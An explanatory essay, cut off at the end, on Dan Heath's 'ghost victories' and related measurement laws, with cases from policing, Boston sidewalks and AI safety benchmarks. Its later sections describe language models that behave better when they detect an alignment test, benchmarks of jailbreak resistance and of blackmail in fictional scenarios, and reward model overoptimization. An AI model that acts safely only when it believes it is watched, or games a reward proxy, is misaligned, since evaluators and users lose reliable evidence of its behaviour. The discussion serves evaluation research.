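# Ghost victories: Dan Heath's term for measured success that hides real failure

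## What Heath means by a ghost victory, and how it relates to Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

A ghost victory is a success on paper that hides a failure to achieve what people wanted. The term comes from *Upstream: The Quest to Solve Problems Before They Happen* (2020), by the American business writer Dan Heath, who applies it to hospitals, police departments and city governments that met their targets without achieving what the targets stood for. The two best-known warnings of this kind about measurement are Goodhart's law, which came from British monetary policy, and Campbell's law, which came from the evaluation of American social programmes. Artificial intelligence researchers face the same problem because they train and grade their models by scores, and they mostly discuss it as Goodhart's law. They rarely if ever use Heath's phrase, and applying it to AI stretches it beyond the organisations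 he wrote about.

Heath is a senior fellow at Duke University's CASE center, which supports social entrepreneurs. He wrote four bestsellers with his brother Chip, including *Made to Stick* and *Switch*, before writing *Upstream* alone. In it, he argues that people spend nearly all their effort reacting to problems and far too little preventing them. He calls preventive work "upstream", after a public health parable in which two friends keep pulling drowning children out of a river until one goes upstream to find whoever is throwing them in.

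His main business example is the travel site Expedia, which he describes in The Future of Work podcast's *Dan Heath Transcript* (2020). In 2012, for every 100 people who booked on the site, 58 later phoned the call centre. About 20 million calls that year were from customers who only wanted a copy of their itinerary, and at about five dollars each, these calls cost the company $100 million. Expedia rewarded its call centre for short calls and satisfied callers, and the calls were getting shorter, but nobody was responsible for making them unnecessary. Once a team took on that job, it found simple fixes, such as letting customers retrieve their itineraries themselves and keeping more confirmation emails out of spam folders. Heath tells this as a story about divided responsibility, but it also shows how a measure can keep improving while a company pays for millions of avoidable calls.

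### Why prevention runs on stand-in measures

Successful prevention is harder to see than a firefighter putting out a fire, because it means that something did not happen. Heath got his favourite illustration from a deputy police chief in a Canadian city. One officer stands in plain view at a dangerous intersection during the morning commute, and drivers slow down. Another hides around a corner from a forbidden right turn and tickets everyone who makes it. If the first officer prevents a crash, neither the officer nor the driver will ever know. The deputy chief thought the first officer had done more for public safety, but that the second would get the promotion because the second comes back with a stack of tickets.

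The first officer's only evidence is the number of accidents at that corner before and after she started standing there. In The Art of Manliness' *Solve Problems Before They Become Problems*, another interview from 2020, Heath says that upstream success looks like numbers moving on a page and that he finds it less satisfying than a rescue.

Organizations depend even more on proxy measures when results take years to appear. Chicago's public schools raised their graduation rate from 52% to 78%, one of the big successes in *Upstream*, but a school has to wait four years to see whether a ninth-grader graduates. Shen's reading notes on the book explain that schools therefore need earlier measures, such as grades or promotion to the next year. Chicago's staff used early signs like these to identify ninth-graders who were falling off track while there was still time to help them. LinkedIn found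 a similar early measure for the recruiting software it sells by annual subscription. About four weeks into a subscription, its analysts could predict fairly well which customers would renew eleven months later. The company moved staff from last-minute efforts to keep customers to helping new ones get started, and Heath reports that cancellations fell by half within a year or two.

A number like this is a measure, or proxy, that stands in for a goal that is hard to observe directly. A more rigorous way to find out whether prevention worked is to withhold the programme from a comparable group and compare the results. The University of Chicago Crime Lab ran a randomised trial of this kind on Becoming a Man, a school programme that teaches teenage boys to manage anger. Participants had 28% fewer arrests than the control group and 45% fewer arrests for violent crime. But the researchers needed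 arrest records from the police and took almost a year to finish the analysis, and no manager can run such a trial for every decision. Heath prefers what he calls scoreboards to one-off trials. He wants a group to take ownership of a problem and use a steady flow of data to guide its work, asking what progress it can make this week.

That preference makes the choice of data more important. A team that adjusts its work to a scoreboard every week will go wrong every week if the scoreboard does not track the goal. Heath recognizes this problem, and in the same interview he calls data both essential and a minefield.

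### Three kinds, one baseball team

Heath defines a ghost victory as "a superficial success that cloaks failure", which people risk when the way they measure success doesn't match the results they want to see in the world. The Lean Thinker's *Ghost Victories* reprints his definition with permission. Heath distinguishes three kinds of ghost victory. In the passage that Shen quotes, he illustrates all three with a baseball team that wants to win games and judges itself by home runs, the long hits that let a batter circle all the bases and score.

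In the first kind of ghost victory, the measure improves and people wrongly credit their own work. The team hits more home runs and applauds itself, but every other team in the league is also hitting more because the pitching has got worse.

In the second kind, the work does improve the measure, but the measure is poorly aligned with the goal. The team doubles its home runs but wins hardly any more games, because winning also depends on pitching and fielding.

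In the third kind, the measure becomes the goal, and pursuing it undermines the work. Under pressure to hit home runs, several players start taking steroids and get caught. Heath considers this the most destructive of the three and calls it "essentially a special case of the second" (quoted in Goodreads' *Upstream Quotes*).

The first kind fits the definition less well than the other two. When a police chief takes credit for a nationwide fall in crime, the fall is still real and residents are still safer, so the measure still matches the result. But the chief's programme failed, and the harm comes later, when the city keeps paying for it or another city copies it. The definition therefore covers the first kind only if "the actual results we want" have to be produced by the work itself. That is a sensible requirement for a group that has to decide what to do next.

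The third kind is a special case of the second only if the goal includes everything the club would be sorry to lose. Steroids might well increase wins along with home runs, at least until somebody tests the players. If so, home runs and wins rise together, and the damage falls on other things the club cares about but does not count, such as its players' health and its reputation. Heath seems to read the goal this broadly. Admired Leadership's *Upstream* summarises his advice to do what he calls pre-gaming before adopting a measure, which means imagining how someone could meet it while missing or harming the goal.

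### What Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell wrote

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, gave a paper about a failed forecast, *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, at a conference in Australia. Economists working with data from the 1960s had found a stable relationship between the amount of money in the British economy, people's incomes and interest rates. It seemed that the authorities could therefore control the growth of money by setting interest rates. In 1971 they dropped their ceilings on bank lending and relied on interest rates instead. Banks, now free to compete, raised the rates they paid to attract deposits, and the broad money supply grew far faster than the old equations predicted.

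Goodhart wrote in a half-joking aside that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In this case, the regularity had described how banks and their customers behaved under the old rules. When the rules changed, they did not cheat but simply did what suited them under the new ones.

Most people know Goodhart's law in a later, broader version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving Ratings': Audit in the British University System* (1997), which discusses the inspections and performance ratings that had spread through British higher education. Strathern gave the example of the upper-second-class degree, which becomes less useful to employers for judging any particular student the more everyone expects students to get one. She credited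 the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin with making the link to Goodhart. Her version concerns the usefulness of a single number, whereas Goodhart's concerns a statistical relationship between quantities.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who helped to found programme evaluation, reached a similar conclusion independently in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Campbell's law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. One of his examples came from Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, where private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. The schools paid them by the gain in each child's test score, and the contractors taught the answers to questions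 on the final test. The payments corrupted both the scores, which no longer measured what the children knew, and the teaching, because the children spent their lessons memorising answers.

| | What goes wrong | Does it take pressure on the measure? | Does the work itself get worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heath's first kind | The number improves for reasons unrelated to the work | No | No, though useless work may continue |
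| Heath's second kind | The number improves and the goal does not | No, a bad choice at the start is enough | Not necessarily; effort goes to waste |
| Heath's third kind | People pursue the number at the goal's expense | Yes | Yes |
| Goodhart's law | A statistical relationship breaks down once someone relies on it for control | Yes | The law is silent on this |
| Campbell's law | The number becomes corrupt and distorts the work | Yes | Yes |

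Neither law covers the first kind of ghost victory, which is a mistake about causes. It can happen even when nobody has tied rewards or penalties to the number or mentioned it to the people doing the work. A club that started counting home runs only after the season ended would still mistake a rise caused by a league-wide slump in pitching for its own improvement.

Whether the second kind falls under Goodhart's law depends on the measure's history. Suppose the club found in its records that seasons with many home runs were usually winning seasons, but the pattern broke once it started chasing home runs. That is close to the original form of Goodhart's law. Now suppose nobody checked the records, and home runs had never had much to do with this club's results. The club would still end up with many home runs and few extra wins, but no regularity would have collapsed, because there was none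 to begin with. Looking at old data before adopting the measure would have caught the second case but not the first, where the old data were encouraging. To catch the first, the club has to keep checking, after it adopts the measure, that more home runs still come with more wins.

The third kind of ghost victory is close to Campbell's law, which covers both corruption of a measure and distortion of the activity it measures. Steroid users' home runs were counted correctly, but the pressure distorted the play. In one of Heath's examples, a hospital leaves patients outside in ambulances so that the clock on their waiting time does not start, which corrupts both the number and the care. Someone trying to repair the damage would want to know whether the measure, the activity or both had been corrupted, because stricter counting would not stop steroid use.

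### Four variants of Goodhart's law

By the 2010s, "Goodhart's law" had become a label for several different mechanisms. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), a short paper written partly with AI in mind, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant tried to separate them into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The home-run examples used here to illustrate the variants are not from the paper.

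The regressional variant arises because a measure is never a perfect copy of the goal, so selecting for a high measure also selects for the error in it. A club that signs last season's leading home-run hitters is selecting for luck as well as ability. If ability and luck are independent and both follow a normal curve, then a player who finished *m* home runs above the league average has an expected ability of *m* × V(ability) / (V(ability) + V(luck)) above it, where V is the variance, a measure of how widely each one spreads. If the two spread equally, a player who was 20 above average last year should finish about 10 above average this year. The measure is still worth using, but it overstates the ability of the top hitters even when nobody has gamed it.

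In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range of the measure fails at extreme values. Clubs that hit somewhat more home runs may win somewhat more games, but a line-up chosen only for power may be unable to run or field. Past seasons provide little evidence about such a team because no club has tried one.

The causal variant occurs when someone tries to reach a goal by changing a measure that is correlated with it but doesn't cause it. Strong clubs hit many home runs and win many games. If a weak club moves its outfield fence closer to the batter, both it and visiting teams will hit more home runs, so it won't necessarily win more games.

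The last variant, adversarial, occurs when other people with their own aims learn which measure counts and use it to serve those aims, which weakens its connection with the original goal. For example, a baseball player whose contract pays a bonus for each home run has a reason to try to hit one even when a smaller hit would win the game. Manheim and Garrabrant classify a version of Campbell's law as adversarial.

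Heath's third kind overlaps with the adversarial variant, as the steroid users show, but a measure can also become the mission with no second party involved. A manager might set a home-run target and, three seasons later, have forgotten what it was for. The categories don't match exactly because Heath sorts cases by what happened to the mission, while Manheim and Garrabrant sort them by the mechanism that broke the link between measure and goal. AI training is another example. The training process has no stake in the score, yet it can push a model's score far past the range in which it tracked the goal. The result resembles Heath's third kind, but Manheim and Garrabrant's list would class it as extremal or causal unless the model had goals of its own.

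His second kind of ghost victory corresponds to several variants on their list for the same reason. A team could hit twice as many home runs without winning more games because of lucky signings, a lopsided line-up or a shorter fence, and Heath's category does not distinguish between these causes. All four variants begin with a measure that at some point tracked the goal, but Heath's category also includes measures that were poor choices from the start, as in his example of sidewalk repair in Boston.

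The first kind has no counterpart among the four, which all involve someone selecting for a measure or trying to change it. It is close to the regressional variant, though, when an organisation seeks help after an unusually bad year. In 1999 the New England Patriots, an American football club, hired the doctor Marcus Elliott after a season with 22 hamstring injuries. Elliott replaced uniform weight training with programmes built around each player's muscle imbalances, and the next season the team had three hamstring injuries. Heath presents this as a clear success for prevention, and a drop that large may well be one. But very bad years usually involve some bad luck, so part of the drop would probably have happened with the old training too. The Patriots' average over several seasons and the number of hamstring injuries at other clubs in the same year would give some idea of how much.

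## First kind: taking credit for a change that happened everywhere

Heath's main example of misplaced credit is an imaginary police chief who boasts that local crime has fallen 20% over the past few years. In his interview with The Art of Manliness, Heath asks how clever the chief would look if crime had also fallen 20% nationwide, and whether the chief's work would count as a success or a failure if it had fallen 30% nationwide. He also worries that officers might be recording serious crimes as lesser ones, which is a separate problem with how crimes are counted.

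Suppose the chief's city had 1,000 robberies a year before a new policy and 800 after it. If robberies fell 20% elsewhere too, the city could have expected 800 without the policy, which therefore seems to have prevented nothing. If they fell 30% elsewhere, the city could have expected 700. It had 100 more than that, or about 14% too many, and the chief's success now looks like a failure. The calculation is a subtraction:

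estimated effect = local change − change elsewhere

This gives −20 − (−20) = 0 percentage points in the first case and −20 − (−30) = +10 in the second, where a plus sign means more crime than expected.

The subtraction depends mainly on the assumption that, without the policy, the city would have followed the same path as everywhere else. A city that was losing its main employer at the time might have done worse than average under any chief. The comparison also understates the policy's effect if other places copied it and benefited. And if the city adopted the policy after an unusually bad year, it would probably have improved faster than other places anyway.

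### New York in the 1990s

All of these problems come up in the argument over New York City. Rudy Giuliani won the 1993 election for mayor on a promise to cut crime, and he and his police commissioner, William Bratton, adopted "broken windows" policing. The criminologists George Kelling and James Q. Wilson had proposed in 1982 that visible disorder, such as graffiti and public drug use, invites serious crime, so police can prevent serious crime by dealing with disorder. Officers began making many more arrests for offences like fare-dodging and smoking marijuana in public. The murder rate fell sharply, and Giuliani credited the theory in his 2001 farewell address.

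Klahr's *How a Theory of Crime and Policing Was Born, and Went Terribly Wrong* sets out the case against him, which comes mainly from Bernard Harcourt, a law professor at Columbia University. Crime had started to fall in New York before Giuliani's election, and from about 1991 violent crime fell across the country, including in cities that did nothing like broken windows policing. Harcourt's most damaging comparison is with Los Angeles, where the police department was mired in scandal, yet by his account crime fell as much as in New York. If so, New York had no extra drop in crime for broken windows policing to explain.

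Kelling had better evidence than the city-wide totals. In 2001 he and a colleague reported that crime had fallen sharply in the New York neighbourhoods where arrests for minor offences had risen sharply. Harcourt re-examined the study in 2006 and argued that it did not account for reversion to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to come back down. The fall in crime in the 1990s followed a steep rise, and bigger spikes had been followed by bigger falls in earlier decades too. If the police made most of their arrests where crime had just shot up, those neighbourhoods would have improved most even if the arrests had no effect.

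Peter Moskos, a criminologist at John Jay College and former Baltimore police officer, thinks the police deserve far more credit than this. In Statecraft's *How to Beat Crime in New York City*, an interview about his book *Back from the Brink*, he says reported robberies in the city fell from more than 100,000 in 1981 to 16,600 in a recent year. In one year, New York accounted for a quarter of the national fall in crime. The city had about 3% of the country's people, so even allowing for its high crime rate at the start, crime must have fallen much faster there than in the rest of the country that year.

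Moskos also relies on timing. Crime fell first in the subways, where Bratton had run a separate transit police force with the same methods and some of the same people he later brought to the city police. The comparison is useful because the subways and the streets above them had the same economy and the same crack epidemic. Above ground, Moskos says, crime "dropped off a cliff" in August 1994. The department had recently started CompStat, a series of meetings at which senior officers grilled precinct commanders about crime in their areas. That August the meetings began to use data on individual officers, and the chiefs discovered that most officers were making no arrests. Slow-moving causes proposed for the crime decline, such as the removal of lead from petrol, can't easily explain a turn in a single month.

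Moskos thinks crime fell nationally partly because police from other cities came to New York, saw what worked and copied it at home. If he is right, subtracting the national trend understates what New York achieved. But copying can't explain why crime was already falling nationally in 1991, and it is hard to see how it explains Los Angeles. Moskos also tells the story entirely from the point of view of police officers, who have an obvious stake in policing getting the credit. Anyone who looks for a turning point after the event has a good chance of finding some reform close to it, so the subway evidence seems stronger than the August date.

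The two men could both be right, because they are partly arguing about different things. Harcourt criticises broken windows, while Moskos credits a wider reorganisation that included counting shootings for the first time and making specialist units work nights and weekends, when most of the crime happened. Klahr reports that social scientists generally agree broken windows probably had a modest effect, but few of them believe it caused the 60 or 70% fall in violent crime once credited to it. Giuliani therefore claimed too much credit, though he may have deserved some. His predecessor, David Dinkins, also deserved some, because he pushed through the hiring of thousands of extra officers, but he lost the election before they could make much difference.

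### The fall in murder since the pandemic

Politicians are making similar claims again. In May, Demsas (2026) wrote in *Why is crime falling everywhere?* that the United States was about to have its lowest homicide year since the nineteenth century, and that mayors and governors were crediting their own policies. Since those policies differ widely and the decline is nationwide, most of them can explain at most a small part of it.

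Reversion to the mean must account for some of the fall, because violence had jumped in 2020. But crime is now lower than the trend before 2020 would have predicted, so reversion can't explain all of it. Demsas thinks that police forces across the country quietly did the bare minimum after the protests of 2020 and have since gone back to work. In San Francisco, for example, officers wrote hardly any citations from the start of the pandemic until about January 2024. This explanation credits officers' willingness to work rather than any mayor's programme.

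Comparing American cities can test a mayor's claim, but testing a claim about a national cause requires comparing countries. Demsas links to data showing that crime fell during the pandemic in Denmark, Britain, Spain and Italy but rose in Germany, Portugal and the United States. So the pandemic alone doesn't explain the American rise, and its end doesn't fully explain the fall.

### If crime fell, what was the failure?

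The case of the chief whose city lagged behind a 30% national fall in crime fits Heath's definition well, because the 20% figure hid 100 robberies that a typical city would have avoided. The objection that a fall in crime is real whoever caused it doesn't change this. That objection has more force for the chief who merely matched the national trend, because nobody in that city was worse off than they would have been.

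The harm comes from keeping and copying the programme. Broken windows gives some idea of how large that harm can be, even if the policy did some good. Harcourt says that complaints of police misconduct in New York rose steeply from 1993. The policy later grew into "stop and frisk", under which officers stopped and searched people who looked suspicious. In 2008 they made nearly 250,000 stops for what they called furtive movements, and found a gun in about one in 1,500 of them. A federal court found the practice unconstitutional in 2013 because it singled out young black and Hispanic men. Police chiefs elsewhere announced that they would introduce broken windows "tomorrow", which dismayed Kelling, who thought it needed careful training and oversight.

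Kelling later defended the policy by arguing that public order was worth having regardless of its effect on crime. He may be right, but Giuliani had promoted the policy as a way to reduce violent crime, and voters who believed him had no reason to ask whether order alone justified it.

### AI safety scores that rise with capability

Heath doesn't apply the idea to AI, but a developer can make the chief's mistake when a new model scores higher on a safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule. The new model is usually more capable overall, so its score might have risen without any work on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which benchmarks have this problem.

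They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on its results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of those results that varied most between models, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. They did the same with training compute, the amount of calculation used to make each model.

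| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |

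In every row, a higher score means a safer model. TruthfulQA's correlation of about 0.81 is similar to that between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, so TruthfulQA ranked the models much as another capability test would have. About half of the benchmarks behaved like this. On sycophancy, the more capable models did worse, so a developer who improved that score while making a more capable model would have had a good claim to the credit.

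A high correlation doesn't prove that safety work achieved nothing. Rich developers may train bigger models and also spend more on making them truthful, in which case size and truthfulness would rise together for different reasons. Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into chat assistants, and the correlation for TruthfulQA was still 0.70. This partly answers the objection, because most of the pattern was there before that training began.

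Their clearest example concerns calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. Mathematically it is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

The calibration error is large when a model is right only half the time when it claims to be 90% sure. The refinement term shrinks as the model gets more answers right with confidence. A more accurate model can therefore get a better Brier score without becoming better at judging its own uncertainty. Across chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with Brier scores, but only 0.20 with a measure based on calibration error alone. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model.

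As with crime, a more truthful model is arguably good for its users whoever gets the credit. Ren and colleagues reply that safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability won't solve. They also reject the assumption that capability is a "rising tide that lifts all boats", because more capable models contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

### What later studies found

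The models in that study, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, are now outdated. In a companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team warned that the correlations could change. TruthfulQA scores had been less correlated with capability among weaker models, and the team thought sycophancy might also become more correlated with capability as models improved.

Later results depend heavily on the tasks in the benchmark. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how likely models are to take harmful actions in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models compared and also among the most likely to take harmful actions.

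Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the older problem was still present in several areas. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same kind. This held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy score did track reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ as their only measure of bias, so an improvement in reasoning could easily look like progress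 on bias. Tests of whether models turn down harmless requests did not show this pattern.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent pattern for models that act as agents, using tools and carrying out tasks. Across about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, scores on two knowledge tests had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When the researchers roughly doubled the number of models, the last two figures moved to 0.34 and −0.16, but the samples were too small to establish that either had changed. The researchers were cautious because an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, had vanished when the sample grew to 18.

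### Models that recognise a test

A harder case is a model that behaves well in an alignment test partly because it detects that it is being tested. Alignment tests check whether a model acts as its developers intended. Suppose a developer retrains a model, its rate of bad behaviour in these tests falls from 10% to 2%, and the developer credits the training. Researchers then disguise the tests so that the model can't distinguish them from real use, and the rate is 7%. If the old model's rate was 10% in both settings, only three points of the eight-point improvement would carry over to real use.

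The developer, like the chief, has credited the wrong cause. But crime in the chief's city did fall, whereas most of this model's improvement appears only in tests, so the case also belongs to Heath's second kind. Fictional scenarios like the ones Wang and colleagues used can have this problem. Comparing the model with its rivals wouldn't necessarily reveal it, because if more capable models are better at spotting tests, a whole generation's scores could improve together. Comparing the same model on obvious and disguised versions of a test would be more informative.

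### The rising tides test

To guard against false credit, Heath proposes a "rising tides" test, which involves asking, before adopting a measure, which outside factors could move it. It is one of three tests that the blog The Lean Thinker lists in its account of his pre-gaming advice. The blog's author once worked at a large company whose costs depended heavily on the price of a raw material. Managers got bonuses when the price fell and bad reviews when it rose, although neither change had anything to do with how they were doing their jobs.

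For AI safety scores, the most obvious outside factor is general capability, and the equivalent test is to compare models of equal capability. A better test is to apply a safety method to one copy of a model and not to another. Ren and colleagues note that researchers have often moved away from such controls once a benchmark became popular, and they prefer to build the control into the measure, as the calibration error does. Wang and colleagues made a rough equal-capability comparison by adjusting for scores on their two knowledge tests. Models from different developers still differed substantially in safety, so something besides measured capability affected the scores, though the data can't show whether it was safety training.

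The AI version of the test has the same weakness as comparing New York with the rest of the country. If one developer invents a good safety method and all the others adopt it, models of equal capability will look equally safe, and the method will seem to have had no effect.

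## Second kind: meeting a measure that misses the goal

The problem with Boston's sidewalk repairs was which sidewalks the city fixed, not who fixed them. For years the city based much of the work on residents' requests to 311, its phone line and app for non-emergency problems. Under that system, a year is good if the city handles many requests quickly and the people who made them are pleased. The City of Boston (2019) set targets of this sort for other services. It aimed to respond to at least 80% of complaints about things like unshovelled sidewalks within two business days, and to get an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for how it handled 311 requests from the people who made them.

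In Heath's telling, the change began when an official asked a question that Shen quotes: "What are we trying to accomplish, ultimately, with these repairs?" If the aim was to help people walk around the city, the city should have been fixing broken sidewalks that many people used, whether or not anyone had complained.

Requests were a poor guide to those. Engineers inspected all 1,600 miles of the city's sidewalks. *What do data and broken sidewalks have to do with equity?*, by Stantec, the engineering firm that worked on the project, reports that the areas with the highest incomes sent in the most complaints, although their sidewalks were often good, and that sidewalks in lower-income areas were significantly worse. Planetizen's *Sidewalks Maintenance Matches Neighborhood Affluence in Boston* (2018) cites *Boston Globe* figures showing that 65% of sidewalks in Roxbury and Dorchester were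 in fair or poor condition, while 68% of those downtown and in the wealthy Back Bay were in good condition.

Boston also needed about half a billion dollars of sidewalk repairs and had $11 million a year to spend on them. At that rate, the backlog would take about 45 years to clear, so repairing a passable block in Back Bay meant a longer wait for a bad one in Dorchester.

### How far requests explain the gap

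In *Where the Sidewalk Ends* (2023), Harvard political scientist Justin de Benedictis-Kessner checked whether sidewalks improved at different rates in different neighbourhoods. He used two city surveys, from 2012 and 2015, that scored every stretch of sidewalk from 0 to 100. He matched about 24,500 stretches across the surveys, then added census data and the 311 repair requests that residents made in between, leaving out reports that city workers filed through their own app. He studied the change in each score rather than its level, so permanent features of a street, such as heavy foot traffic, could not by themselves produce a difference.

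Sidewalks improved by an average of 1.6 points in areas with an above-median share of white residents and got worse by 0.9 in the other half. The gap remained when he allowed for the sidewalks' condition in 2012. It is small on a 100-point scale, and an area's racial make-up accounted for less than 1% of the variation between streets. But it favored the wrong areas, since most of the city's worst sidewalks were in the half with fewer white residents. The evidence on income is much weaker. Richer areas gained 0.4 points and poorer ones lost 0.4, a difference that could easily be chance, although the study's abstract says sidewalk changes divided along income as well as race.

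The racial gap was smaller where residents had made more requests. His regression implies that, where nobody had made a request, a street in an area that was 80% white did about 5 points better than one in an area that was 20% white. Where residents had made three requests on each street, the difference was about 1.4 points. In a simpler plot of averages, the two kinds of neighbourhood drew level at about three requests. These are correlations, and people are probably more likely to call about a sidewalk that is falling apart, so the true effect of a request could be larger than it looks.

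De Benedictis-Kessner also found that streets in whiter areas tended to improve even when nobody had asked. That doesn't fit the simple version of Heath's story, in which the city was only working through a list of requests. He suggests that some residents may have gone directly to politicians, and that city workers may have given certain neighbourhoods extra attention. Workers often log and fix other problems they notice on a job, and they logged an average of 19 such repairs in whiter areas and 16 in the rest. So the reliance on requests was part of the problem, but replacing it would not necessarily have removed the gap.

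The city could not have learned much of this from satisfaction scores. Among people who answered a survey after requesting a sidewalk repair, 67% in whiter areas were satisfied, compared with 40% elsewhere. If half the answers came from each kind of area, overall satisfaction would be about 54%. If people in the less satisfied areas then gave up on 311 until four-fifths of the answers came from whiter areas, overall satisfaction would rise to about 62%, even if the city made no additional repairs.

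The number of complaints is also hard to interpret. CBS News reports that Boston's 311 line received more than 5,700 sidewalk complaints in one recent year, which might reflect bad sidewalks or residents who expect the city to fix them. *When Residents Report* (2025), from the Bloomberg Harvard City Leadership Initiative, draws on research in Buffalo, New York, suggesting that more 311 calls can reflect trust in the city rather than worse conditions.

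### Answering an easier question

Heath uses an idea from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to explain why sensible people choose measures like these. Kahneman wrote about an executive who had invested in Ford stock because he liked Ford's cars. According to the passage that Shen copied from *Upstream*, the executive had replaced a hard question, whether to buy the stock, with an easy one, whether he liked the cars, without noticing the switch.

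Boston replaced the hard question of which repairs would most help people get around with the easier question of which repairs people had asked for. This can go wrong without anyone cheating, even if everyone works hard and answers the easier question correctly.

Kahneman was describing one person's snap judgement, but a city department has years to notice its mistake. It also has good reasons to keep making it. Requests arrive free with an address attached, whereas the city has to pay engineers to walk 1,600 miles. A resident who gets a repair may thank the mayor, and one who never called won't know that the city passed over their street. Residents of some neighbourhoods are also more likely to ask than others, which weakens the respectable argument that a city ought to do what its residents ask.

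### What Boston changed

Boston responded with a programme called StreetCaster. On its *StreetCaster* page, the city promises new networks of sidewalks in the areas that need them most and better handling of 311 requests. Stantec and the city first mapped the routes that people walk most, to schools, shops, parks and public transport. They then mapped where residents were most likely to depend on those routes, using six indicators that included low income, disability and age. Places that scored highly on both, taking population density into account, became target zones.

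Boston replaced all the sidewalks in three of those zones in 2018. In 2019 it increased its sidewalk repair budget by 20% and replaced 3.5 miles in vulnerable areas. According to Stantec, the city has since spent $3 million to $5 million a year in targeted areas. City officials also worked with Harvard's Government Performance Lab on a tool for choosing street projects in general. The lab's *Improving Streets Infrastructure to Advance Mobility and Promote Social Equity in Boston* reports that the tool helped prioritise $70 million of work in its first year.

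These figures show that the city changed where it spent money, but not whether walking became easier or whether the gap that de Benedictis-Kessner measured has narrowed since 2015. A third survey of sidewalk conditions, scored the same way, could show whether the gap has narrowed. The organisations reporting the figures also helped design the tools, so they had an interest in a good result.

The amounts are also small compared with the backlog. In 2026 city staff announced plans to rebuild 75,000 square feet of sidewalk, which is about 1.4 miles of ten-foot-wide sidewalk, according to StreetsblogMASS's *Advocates Call for Accountability from Boston's Streets Cabinet* (2026). Requests have not gone away either. The City of Boston has signed contracts to clear a backlog of them, and its own crews still repair brick sidewalks that people report through 311.

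### Too much of a good score

Developers of AI chatbots also find it hard to measure whether an answer is good. People can judge answers, but not the millions that a model produces in training. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

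In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured what happens when developers push this too far. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, remains the standard demonstration, although the language models it used are long obsolete. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a chatbot against a small reward model and used the large one to check whether the answers were really improving.

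One of their methods, best-of-*n*, is simple enough to do by hand. The chatbot writes *n* answers to the same question, and the small reward model picks its favourite. Choosing from 1,000 answers puts more pressure on the reward model than choosing from four, and is more likely to turn up an answer that it badly overrates. The small model's scores kept rising as *n* grew. The large model's scores rose at first, then levelled off and in some cases fell. Gao and colleagues found that a short formula fitted the results:

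true reward = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

Here true reward is the large model's score compared with where the chatbot started. The distance *d* is the square root of a standard statistical measure, the KL divergence, of how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model: *a* sets how fast answers improve at first, and *b* how quickly the improvement runs out. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1:

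| Distance *d* | Calculation | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × (1 − 0.2) | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 × (1 − 0.5) | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 × (1 − 0.8) | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 × (1 − 1) | 0 |

The answers are best at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), which is 5 here. At 8 they are no better than at 2, and at 10 all the improvement is gone. A developer who saw only the small reward model's score would have no reason to stop at 5, because that score would still look good at 10.

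These values of *a* and *b* make the arithmetic easy but exaggerate the distances. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so 1,000 answers give a *d* of about 2.4 and 60,000 give only about 3.2. A *d* of 5 would take roughly 200 billion answers to a single question. Reinforcement learning, the more common method, changes the chatbot itself and can move it much further. Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve for reinforcement learning, *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, did better.

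### When maximising a proxy does harm

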